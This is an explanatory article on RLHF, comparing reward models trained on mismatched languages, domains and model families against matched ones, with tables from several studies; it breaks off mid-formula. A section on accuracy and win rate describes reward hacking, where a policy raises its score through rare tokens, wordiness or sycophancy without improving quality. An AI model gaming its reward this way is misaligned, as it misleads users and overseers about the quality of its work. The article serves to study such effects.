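# When a mismatched reward model trains a better policy than a matched one

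## How reward models train policies, and what a mismatch is

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a written answer to a prompt. Developers train it on human or AI judgements of which answers are better, then use its scores to improve the language model that writes the answers. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in building a language model, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers often use the result of the check as the reward. They use learned reward models for qualities that are hard to specify, such as whether a reply is helpful or a summary is good.

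In some experiments, a mismatched reward model has unexpectedly done better than a matched one, whose training data resembles the texts it will later score. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on ratings of Spanish conversations and another on English ones, and used each to choose replies for an English-language assistant. Human judges preferred the chosen replies to the assistant's ordinary ones in 71.4% of comparisons with the Spanish reward model and 67.6% with the English one. Each figure comes from about 100 comparisons, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size. However, the study found similar reversals for other languages and other judges, and these need an explanation.

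### From ratings to a reward model

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, raising the probability it assigns to each one, to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Reward optimization starts from the SFT model, and researchers usually measure its benefit by comparison with that model. The model they then train or steer is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs.

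The reward model needs data of its own. In the usual arrangement, people see a prompt with two outputs and pick the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

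Here r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen output scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected output scores further above the chosen one. Adding ten points to every score would change none of the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other outputs for the same prompt. Some datasets have a yes-or-no rating of each output instead of a choice between two. Wu and colleagues used such ratings for summaries and trained those reward models as ordinary classifiers.

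A reward model is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs one number instead of predicting the next token. Because it starts as a language model, it can score answers in a language for which it has seen no ratings. Wu and colleagues built theirs from multilingual base models, which had learned from text in many languages before being trained on ratings. They also assumed that quality carries over between languages, so that a good English answer would still be good when translated into Spanish. They considered this a modest assumption, though less safe for tasks that depend on culture.

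### Optimizing the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the SFT model. To compute it, developers sample many outputs from the policy, divide each output's probability under the policy by its probability under the SFT model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats and is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Developers include the penalty because a policy that drifts too far can lose abilities it already had or produce nonsense that scores well.

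The objective has an exact solution, given in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). If two outputs start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring output ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1, the value that Wu and colleagues used. Optimization therefore only reweights outputs that the SFT model could already produce, and the score of an output that the SFT model would practically never write has practically no effect.

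Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model, because the number of possible outputs is astronomically large. Developers approach it with policy-gradient training: the policy writes some outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring outputs more likely and the others less so. Three algorithms are common, and they differ mainly in how they decide what counts as better:

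- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each output's score with the average score of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt.
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) compares it with the forecast of an additional network, and limits how much one update can change the policy.
- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops the additional network, and measures each score against the mean and the standard deviation of a group of outputs for the same prompt.

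Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that does not change the policy's parameters. The SFT model generates n outputs for a prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. The Spanish-English comparison used this method with n = 64. Researchers often favour best-of-n for comparing reward models because it involves no further training, which separates the reward model's effect from chance variation in a reinforcement-learning run.

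Best-of-n still changes the distribution of the outputs that users receive, so it has a KL divergence too. Rank all the outputs that the SFT model might write by their scores, and let u be the share of them that score no higher than a given output. For a random output, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n outputs it has the density n·u^(n−1), which crowds towards 1. The divergence between these two distributions is

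log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats, which means a typical selected output is about 24 times as probable as it was under the SFT model.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most make the good output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when every output is improbable, as most long texts are. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is less than 0.01 nats. For short answers, where the same output can appear several times among the 64 samples, the true divergence may be much smaller than 3.2 nats.

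### Accuracy, win rate and reward hacking

The reward model is a proxy for the true quality of an output, also called the ground-truth reward, which nobody can observe directly. In simulations, researchers use a second, stronger reward model as the ground truth so that they can measure it.

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the share of output pairs in which the reward model gives the truly better output a higher score. In practice, human labels stand in for true quality. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends on which pairs are tested. Benchmarks use off-policy outputs, which other models or people wrote, but during training the reward model scores on-policy outputs, which come from the policy itself. High benchmark accuracy may therefore be misleading. Accuracy also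 doesn't measure how widely the scores spread over the policy's outputs (the reward variance), which affects how fast the policy learns.

Win rate is the usual test of the optimized policy. A judge sees one output from the optimized policy and one from the SFT model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the optimized policy's output. A win rate of 50% means optimization has produced no measured gain. The judge may be a person or, far more cheaply, an LM judge, which is a language model prompted to choose the better of two outputs. An LM judge can also supply the reward during training, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classes it as one of several types of reward model. Wu and colleagues used LM judges only for evaluation in their experiments.

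Comparing a reward model's judgments of its own selections with human judgments shows how far its scores may be from human opinion. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n can win at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons when the same reward model selects and judges the outputs. For n = 64 the limit is 98.5%, and the win rate will be close to it when outputs are long and varied. When humans judged, the English reward model's selections won 67.6% of comparisons. Most of the gap comes from differences in score that people did not see as differences in quality, or saw the other way round.

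Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving true quality, or while lowering it. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because an accident of the reward model's training made them increase the score. A surface artifact is a feature that the reward model rewards although it is not quality, such as these rare tokens or, more commonly, length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists wordiness and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) among the common forms of reward hacking.

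Hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward also does better on new prompts, but by the wrong measure. Lambert traces the general idea to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in simulations in their 2022 and 2023 work on reward-model overoptimization. They found that true quality rises and then falls as a policy moves further from its starting point.

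### Four kinds of mismatch

A reward model can differ from the policy in language. The source language is that of the reward model's ratings, and the target language is the one the policy writes in.

A reward model can also be mismatched in domain or prompts. One trained on ratings of news summaries may have to score summaries of how-to guides, or one built for chat may have to score code.

The third difference is in the output distribution. The raters judged texts written by other models or people, and the policy writes differently. Almost every training run has some of this mismatch because the policy changes as it learns. Pan and colleagues describe how the policy's outputs move further and further from the rated examples, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Ideally, developers would therefore collect new ratings from time to time.

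Last, the reward model and the policy may come from different model families, meaning that developers built them from different base models. This can happen when a developer uses a publicly available reward model instead of training one. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another, so any evaluation of a reward model should consider the policy it will train.

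Experiments seldom vary only one of these. The English reward model in the opening case matched the policy in language and base model, but it was trained on ratings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated chat transcripts, none of which the policy had written. Changing the language can also change the domain. In the summarization experiments of Wu and colleagues, the German and English texts came from partly different collections, with different shares of news and how-to articles. To interpret a result from a mismatched reward model, a reader therefore needs to know in which respect it was mismatched and what else changed.

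### A mismatched reward model may still be accurate

Mismatch is a fact about where the training data came from. Inaccuracy is a fact about errors on a given set of output pairs. It is natural to expect the one to lead to the other, and often it does, but they can come apart. Wu and colleagues tested their three dialogue reward models on rated pairs in each language:

| Training language of the reward model | Accuracy on English pairs | Accuracy on Russian pairs |
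|---|---|---|
| English | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Spanish | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| Russian | 56.6% | 64.4% |

On English pairs the matched reward model is the most accurate, with the Spanish one three points behind. On Russian pairs the matched reward model is the least accurate of the three, by about twelve points. There were only 135 Russian pairs, so each figure could be off by several points, but probably not by enough to reverse the order. If a Russian policy does better with the Spanish reward model, that model's higher accuracy would therefore be a plausible explanation. The English result is harder to explain, because human judges preferred the assistant trained with the Spanish reward model even though that model was somewhat less accurate on the benchmark.

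### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a mismatched reward model "works" can mean any of the following:

- It beats no optimization. The policy's win rate against the SFT model is above 50%.
- It beats the matched reward model on average, over all the mismatched reward models that the researchers tried.
- The best of several mismatched reward models beats the matched one.

Improving on the unoptimized policy is the easiest result to achieve and the most useful in practice, because it lets developers serve languages for which they have no ratings. The reward model only has to rank the policy's outputs somewhat better than chance. This improvement is not a reason to prefer a mismatched reward model when a matched one is available.

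An average advantage for mismatched reward models would be much more surprising, because it would mean that a developer who picked a source language at random could expect to do better than with ratings in the matching language. Even then, the cause might be a few poor matched reward models, like the Russian one above, rather than any benefit from the mismatch.

When the best of several mismatched reward models beats the matched one, this is weaker evidence that mismatch helps than it looks, because the win may be due to chance. Suppose one matched and five mismatched reward models are equally good, and their win rates differ only because of noise in the evaluation. Each is equally likely to come first, so at least one mismatched model will beat the matched one five times out of six. A developer who can test several reward models may still gain by using the winner, if the result holds on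 a fresh set of prompts. Wu and colleagues write that a reward model from another language "sometimes" gives the better policy. This could describe a win for the best of several, and it could be true even if the matched reward model is better on average.

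## The experiments with reward models from another language

Human ratings of model outputs are expensive to collect, and most languages have hardly any. Wu and colleagues therefore tested whether a reward model trained on ratings in one language could improve a policy that writes in another. It usually could, and it often did as well as or better than a reward model trained on ratings in the policy's own language.

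### How the comparison worked

The policy, its prompts and its outputs were always in the target language. Only the reward model's source language changed.

The first task was summarization. Wu and colleagues used Seahorse, a public dataset in which people answered six questions about each summary. The summaries are in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The experiments used only the answers to the last question, which sums up the others. There were about 14,000 training ratings for English and about 8,000 for each of the other languages. The policies and the reward models all started from mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. Pairing six source languages with six target languages gave 36 combinations, 30 of them mismatched.

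For dialogue, the researchers used the three languages with the most data in OpenAssistant: English (about 22,000 rated pairs), Spanish (14,000) and Russian (2,600). The base model was PaLM-2-XXS, a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family.

They optimized the policies with best-of-64 sampling and with PPO. In dialogue, PPO had almost no effect, with GPT-4 preferring the optimized policy in 48.5% to 52.5% of comparisons. OpenAssistant's creators had also found reinforcement learning ineffective on their data. The dialogue results below therefore come from best-of-64.

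The outputs had four kinds of judge, two of which were language models: GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L, the latter a much larger relative of the dialogue policy. The third kind was people who described themselves as native or advanced speakers. They judged a sample of the English and Spanish outputs, with 250 comparisons for each PPO policy and 100 for each best-of-64 policy. The fourth was the target-language reward model. It scored nearly all the optimized policies higher than the SFT model, but its scores are not a fair way to compare matched and mismatched reward models. Under best-of-64, the matched reward model selects exactly the output that this judge scores highest.

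### Results for summaries

The table gives the best-of-64 win rates against the SFT model, in per cent, as judged by PaLM-2-L. Each row is a reward model and each column a policy. The matched combinations are in bold.

| Source language of the reward model | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | **52.3** | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
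| English | 56.4 | **55.5** | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | **62.4** | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | **63.6** | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | **60.4** | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | **58.0** |

Of the 30 mismatched combinations, 26 beat the SFT model. The four that did not were the Russian and Vietnamese reward models, each used on German and English summaries. In 17 of the 30, the mismatched reward model also beat the matched one for the same policy. All five mismatched reward models did so for Russian summaries, but none did for English summaries.

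On average, however, the mismatch made almost no difference. The mean win rate is 58.8% for the mismatched combinations and 58.7% for the matched ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the means on the same task are 58.4% and 58.6%.

The best mismatched reward model beat the matched one in five of the six target languages. Chance alone would produce about that many wins, but it would not rank the same reward model first in every target language, and the English reward model ranked first in all six.

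The Vietnamese reward model was among the weakest under best-of-64, but GPT-4 ranked it first under PPO for every policy except the Vietnamese one, for which the Turkish reward model was best. The top reward model was therefore a mismatched one in all six languages. Yet the averages were again close, at 58.4% for mismatched combinations and 59.0% for matched ones.

Human judges gave the following win rates:

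| Source language of the reward model | English summaries, best-of-64 | Spanish summaries, best-of-64 | English summaries, PPO | Spanish summaries, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| English | **60.9** | 67.4 | **61.4** | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | **69.0** | 58.7 | **62.7** |
| Russian | 51.9 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 66.3 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 |

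With PPO, the Vietnamese reward model led to the best English summaries, at 66.2% against 61.4% for the English one. For both the English and Spanish policies, four of the five mismatched reward models beat the matched one, and the mismatched average was about one and a half points higher. With best-of-64, the matched reward model beat the mismatched average by three points for English and four and a half for Spanish, where it was the best of all six. Sampling error is about six points either way for a PPO figure and nearly ten for a best-of-64 figure, so these human results cannot establish an advantage for either matched or mismatched reward models.

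### Results for dialogue

The table shows the verdicts of human and LM judges on dialogue, again under best-of-64. The human results include the two English figures given at the start.

| Reward model and policy | Humans | PaLM-2-L | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reward model, English policy | 67.6 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| Spanish reward model, English policy | 71.4 | 59.1 | 50.7 |
| English reward model, Spanish policy | 52.0 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
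| Spanish reward model, Spanish policy | 56.4 | 62.4 | 56.6 |
| English reward model, Russian policy | not tested | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| Russian reward model, Russian policy | not tested | 52.5 | 48.5 |

People preferred the Spanish reward model's choices for both the English and Spanish policies, while both LM judges preferred the English reward model's choices for both. The mismatched reward model therefore won for English according to people, and for Spanish according to the LM judges. A simpler reading is that each judge favoured one reward model and that the match in language mattered little. The gaps in the human preferences are again small enough to be due to chance.

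The largest reversal is in Russian. Training with the English reward model beat training with the Russian one by twelve points when GPT-4 was the judge and by seven when PaLM-2-L was, although there were only 99 Russian prompts. The English reward model was trained on more than eight times as many rated pairs and was also more accurate on Russian pairs.

### Translated data and combined languages

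A developer without ratings in the target language could also machine-translate ratings from another language and train a reward model on the translations. Wu and colleagues tried this for all 30 mismatched combinations of the summarization task. Translation made the reward model's language match the policy's, but the average win rate was slightly lower, at 57.5% compared with 58.8% when the reward model was trained on the original ratings. The researchers took this as weak support for their explanation that a policy is less likely to exploit the quirks of a reward model trained in another language, but they noted that translation errors could equally be the cause.

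Combining two source languages did not help. A reward model trained on both German and English ratings performed about as well as one trained on English ratings alone.

Borrowing a reward model worked less well when the SFT model had also learned from another language. Wu and colleagues trained SFT models on English examples translated into the target language, then aligned them with the English reward model. With best-of-64, and PaLM-2-L as the judge, these models lost to the ordinary target-language SFT model in all five non-English languages. PPO did better, with win rates between 51.9% and 59.6% in four languages, but only 28.8% in German. Translation errors and the previously mentioned differences between the text collections both contributed to the weaker results.

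### What failed to predict the best source language

The researchers tested whether developers could use accuracy on rated outputs in the target language to choose in advance which reward model to borrow. For each target language, they ranked the source languages by accuracy and by win rate, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For summarization, tau averaged about 0.1.

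On Turkish ratings, for example, the Turkish reward model was right 73.2% of the time and the English one 66.5%. But when PaLM-2-L judged the policies, the one trained with the English reward model had a win rate of 67.2%, compared with 60.4% for the one trained with the Turkish reward model. GPT-4 rated the two policies about equal. The reward models were only modestly accurate. The Vietnamese one was right for 71.3% of the Vietnamese summaries, and always giving the more common rating would have been right for 67.9%. People also often disagree about these ratings, which limits how accurate any reward model can be.

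Other properties did no better:

- **Overfitting.** The gap between a reward model's results on its training data and on new data was smallest for Russian, one of the least useful source languages.
- **Amount of data.** The useful source languages were not consistently those with the most text in mT5's pretraining corpus, or the most SFT examples or ratings.
- **Similarity between languages.** The researchers compared the languages on 123 features of sound and grammar from the *World Atlas of Language Structures*. Four features had a statistically significant link to win rates, fewer than the six or so that chance would produce, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Under PPO, English gained most from Vietnamese, an unrelated language.
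- **KL divergence.** Under PPO, the German reward model moved the Vietnamese policy by 1.9 nats and the Turkish one moved it by 4.3, yet GPT-4's win rates were almost the same (62.4% and 62.8%).

KL divergence did matter in one extreme case. PPO moved the Russian policies by only 0.01 to 0.15 nats, and their win rates stayed between 50.0% and 52.5%. These policies changed so little that their win rates are weak evidence about the reward models.

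The best available guide to choosing a source language was how well its reward model had worked for other target languages. A reward model that worked well for one target language usually worked well for the rest, especially under best-of-64. The researchers recommended English as a reasonable default.

### Later studies of learned rewards

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) also compared learned reward models, with newer base models and more varied tasks. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a reward model on each version. On a translated benchmark, the English reward model was more accurate than the matched one in all eight comparisons (four languages, each with two 3-billion-parameter base models), by 2.6 to 6.0 points.

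They then tested the effect on a policy. The openly available model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and each reward model picked the best and the worst. They trained the policy on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. With GPT-4o as the judge, policies trained on the English reward model's choices were better in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and equally good in Chinese.

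These experiments compare matched and mismatched reward models directly, but only the English reward model learned from original text. The others learned from machine translations, so the result may reflect damaged training data more than any benefit from a mismatch. The English model's accuracy advantage also shrank when Hong and colleagues used a larger base model with 7 billion parameters. The matched reward model then led on the Spanish benchmark, 81.0% to 80.1%, and the English one led by less than a point in Italian and Korean.

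Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used a learned reward that needs no separate network. As described earlier, optimization multiplies an output's probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. Reversing this formula recovers a reward from any model that has been through DPO:

r = β × log(probability under the DPO model / probability under its starting model)

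Their DPO model had learned its preferences from English data only. It generated ten answers to each prompt in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, and the researchers used its implicit reward to select the best and worst for another round of DPO. To score a Spanish answer, for example, they paired it with the English version of the prompt and an instruction to reply in Spanish. They also subtracted a penalty for length. After two rounds, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4%, or from 12.3% to 18.2% after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. With a separate set of languages, the uncorrected win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

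Yang and colleagues also varied how they applied the English reward. Keeping the prompt in the original language gave smaller gains, with almost none in German. Translating the answers into English before scoring them made the policy worse in every language except English. On pairs from the four other languages, the translated scores agreed with GPT-4o only 46% to 48% of the time, slightly below chance. Translation removed the language mismatch but apparently also much of the information about quality. The experiment shows that an English reward can improve policies in other languages, but not that it improves them more than a matched reward would, because the researchers trained no policy with a matched reward.

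Developers can also train a reward model on several languages. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) describes reward models that are first trained on related languages and then adapted to the target language. For Catalan, Romanian and French, the resulting policies had higher win rates than policies from conventional RLHF, which used target-language data alone. The gain was smaller for Slovak, where the conventional method already worked well. Because these reward models were also trained on ratings in the target language, their success is evidence for using more languages rather than for using a mismatched reward model.

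Transfer from English can also fail. *MENLO* (2025) trained an LM judge to assess whether text reads as if a native speaker had written it. When trained on English data alone, the judge performed below the baseline across 47 language varieties. Naturalness in English is a poor guide to naturalness in Bengali, so the assumption that quality carries over between languages fails for this task. The experiment measured the judge's performance but did not use the judge to train a policy.

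However, a judge can be useful even if it writes the language poorly. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained Norwegian policies with eight judges. The judges were prompted language models, not reward models trained on ratings, and they could consult an English reference answer. Their own Norwegian ranged from poor to good, with fluency scores between 39 and 84, but all eight policies scored between 92 and 94. The correlation between judge and policy fluency was 0.07. When native speakers compared one of the policies with its judge, Mistral Nemo, the policy had a 91.8% win rate for fluency. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the policy stayed fluent because it learned only from its own outputs, which were already fluent. The reward did not target fluency, so the study provides little evidence about whether a poor writer of Norwegian can judge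 the other qualities of an answer as well as a good one.

### Changing the language of the training questions

Two studies of mathematical and logical reasoning vary the language in which the policy is trained, which Wu and colleagues kept matched to the target. Both train policies with GRPO on questions in one language and test them in many. The main reward comes from a program that checks the answer, and a correct number is correct in any language, so these studies are not further evidence about mismatched reward models, though they are easy to mistake for it.

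Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics problems translated into different languages. They tested it in ten languages on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. Training in English gave an average accuracy of 62.7%, Chinese 66.0% and German 71.5%. The model trained in German also beat the one trained in English on English questions, by 91.0% to 85.8%. With a second base model, SmolLM3-3B-Base, training in German again gave a higher average than training in English (69.9% to 64.6%), but not a higher score on English questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the same languages produced only small differences.

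The model trained on German questions had stopped reasoning in German. On a harder set of problems, none of its answers to German questions stayed in German, and the example that Huang and colleagues print is mostly in English. When they added a prompt and a reward for using the language of the question, accuracy on this set fell from 61.4% to 52.0%, below the 55.7% of the model trained in English. Much of the advantage of German training therefore seems to depend on letting the model switch languages.

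In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, with nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eleven training languages. Their puzzles came from a generator that can produce new examples in each language and adjust the difficulty to the model's success rate. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight attempts at each prompt. The main reward was for a correct answer, with smaller bonuses for using the right format and reasoning in the chosen language. The results below are gains over the original model, in percentage points, on new examples of the puzzle types used in training. They come from runs that rewarded reasoning in English, which worked better on average than reasoning in the language of the question.

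| Language of the test | Trained in the same language | Trained in the best other language | Trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 21.8 |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 22.6 (Russian) | 20.5 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 25.6 (Telugu) | 22.7 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 18.9 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 17.3 |

Training in the test language gave the largest average gain for all eleven languages. The advantage was greatest for languages with little text on the internet. Swahili, for example, gained 32.2 points from its own data and 20.5 from the next best language. English was not the best substitute for any of the other ten. Spanish data improved French results nearly as much as French data did.

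On puzzle types absent from training, a reward model from another language did better than one from the test language in five of the eleven cases, but always by less than a point. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

Some runs damaged abilities that the puzzles did not exercise. Qwen3-4B, which had already been through post-training, lost an average of 15.7 points on hard mathematics problems in the training language and 20.7 points in other languages. Training on English questions mostly avoided these losses and was the safest choice for preserving the model's existing abilities, though it was a poor way to improve performance on the puzzles. The runs did not use a KL penalty. Adding one might have limited the damage but also reduced the gains.

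## Changing the domain, the prompts or the model family instead

Wu and colleagues built each reward model from the same base model as its policy, so the two differed mainly in language. Other researchers have varied the base model, the prompts, the source of the rated outputs or the subject matter. Their results are mostly unfavourable to mismatched reward models, especially in reinforcement learning. A few experiments favour them, but most of these lack a properly matched reward model for comparison.

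### Reward models built from a relative of the policy

The most extensive evidence on model families comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model scores one correct answer and three wrong ones, and passes if the correct answer gets the highest score, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether a reward model with a high benchmark score is useful to a policy. Their policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The first experiment used best-of-16 sampling, in which the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The prompts came from seven test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction following, among other skills. The correlation between a reward model's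 benchmark score and the average quality of its selected answers was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to best-of-16 performance.

PPO takes much more compute, and the second experiment used only 17 reward models. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine test sets. A version of the same model trained with DPO scores 60.3. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu 3 family and were trained on preference data that included the PPO prompts. With these, the policy reached between 59.5 and 60.7, although the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Above a moderate level, higher accuracy had no visible benefit. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

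The researchers made three more reward models deliberately bad by training them on data with the preferences reversed. The remaining five were mismatched in either their starting model or their training data. The table shows four of these beside comparable matched ones. The researchers trained all seven reward models at the same learning rate, for one pass through their data. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are two collections of preference pairs, and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection.

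| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (second run) | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (second run) | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
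| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The last two columns average different test sets, so they are comparable only from row to row.

Starting the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tulu, with the same preference data, raised the best-of-16 score by one to three points but lowered the PPO score by three to six. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 produced a PPO policy that scored 54.5, barely above where it started. One of the deliberately bad reward models, which did worse than guessing on the benchmark, produced a policy that scored 54.2. The nine matched reward models gave PPO scores within 1.2 points of each other, so a drop of three to six points is unlikely to be noise.

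Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can fail in PPO even when it shares the policy's base model.

Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, because different families usually divide text into tokens differently, which complicates PPO. Their results therefore don't show what happens with a more distant family, and the restriction excluded some promising candidates. On the benchmark's mathematics questions, for example, a reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was right 71.6% of the time, slightly more often than one built from the far larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (69.9%). It is unknown whether that advantage would carry over to PPO training of a Tulu policy.

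Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model. For best-of-n, their results give no reason to avoid a reward model trained from a related model.

### Reward models trained on other prompts

The reward model in the last row of the table matched the policy's family but was trained only on Skywork data. Its PPO score was one to two points lower than those of the reward models trained on Tulu data, and its best-of-16 score was about four points lower. A similar reward model trained for two epochs on the Skywork data had a PPO score of 57.0, about three points below the matched ones.

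Malik and colleagues attribute the PPO loss to the difference in prompts, but the two collections also differ in size, with about 270,000 pairs in Tulu and 80,000 in Skywork. The Tulu pairs also include answers generated by the Tulu SFT model, so they match the policy's outputs as well as its prompts. Any of these differences could explain a loss of this size.

Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs did no harm; the resulting PPO score was 60.4. Unfamiliar prompts therefore seem to be a problem only when they replace familiar ones.

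### Why best-of-n and PPO can disagree

In best-of-16, the KL divergence is at most 1.8 nats, and the reward model scores only ordinary outputs of the SFT model. In PPO, each update changes the outputs that the reward model scores next. Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary Tulu answers well but overrates some unusual kind of answer. Best-of-16 will seldom sample such answers, but PPO can train the policy to produce them often.

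The size of the scores also matters in PPO. If a developer multiplied every score by ten, best-of-16 would select the same answers. In PPO, the change would have the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by ten, and the policy would move much further. Two reward models that rank answers equally well can therefore produce different policies. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the Llama-based reward models with β set to 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. This makes a difference in scale a less likely explanation, although the two β values are close.

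A third possibility is that reward models favour text from their own model family. Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight models to 977 prompts and found that reward models built from Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did. Those built from Tulu and Qwen favoured their own families in the same way. This bias can do little harm in best-of-16, where all the candidates come from one model. In PPO, it could push a Tulu policy towards the style of Llama Instruct without improving its answers.

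Malik and colleagues measured the gap without isolating its cause. Their result is consistent with the proof by Razin and colleagues that a reward model can suit one policy but not another. It also limits how far best-of-n evidence, such as the human preferences for the Spanish reward model in the opening example, applies to reinforcement learning.

### When the policy drifts away from the rated outputs

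Even a matched reward model becomes mismatched as the policy changes during training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analysed this drift in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and tried to correct it without collecting new ratings.

A reward model cannot reproduce human judgement everywhere, so training makes it most accurate on the outputs in its data, which here come from the SFT model. Ackermann and colleagues show that the usual procedure may not reach the best policy even with unlimited ratings of those outputs.

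Their remedy is importance weighting, a standard statistical method for using data from one distribution to learn about another. They retrain the reward model on the original pairs, but multiply each pair's loss by this weight:

weight = [π(chosen) × π(rejected)] / [π₁(chosen) × π₁(rejected)]

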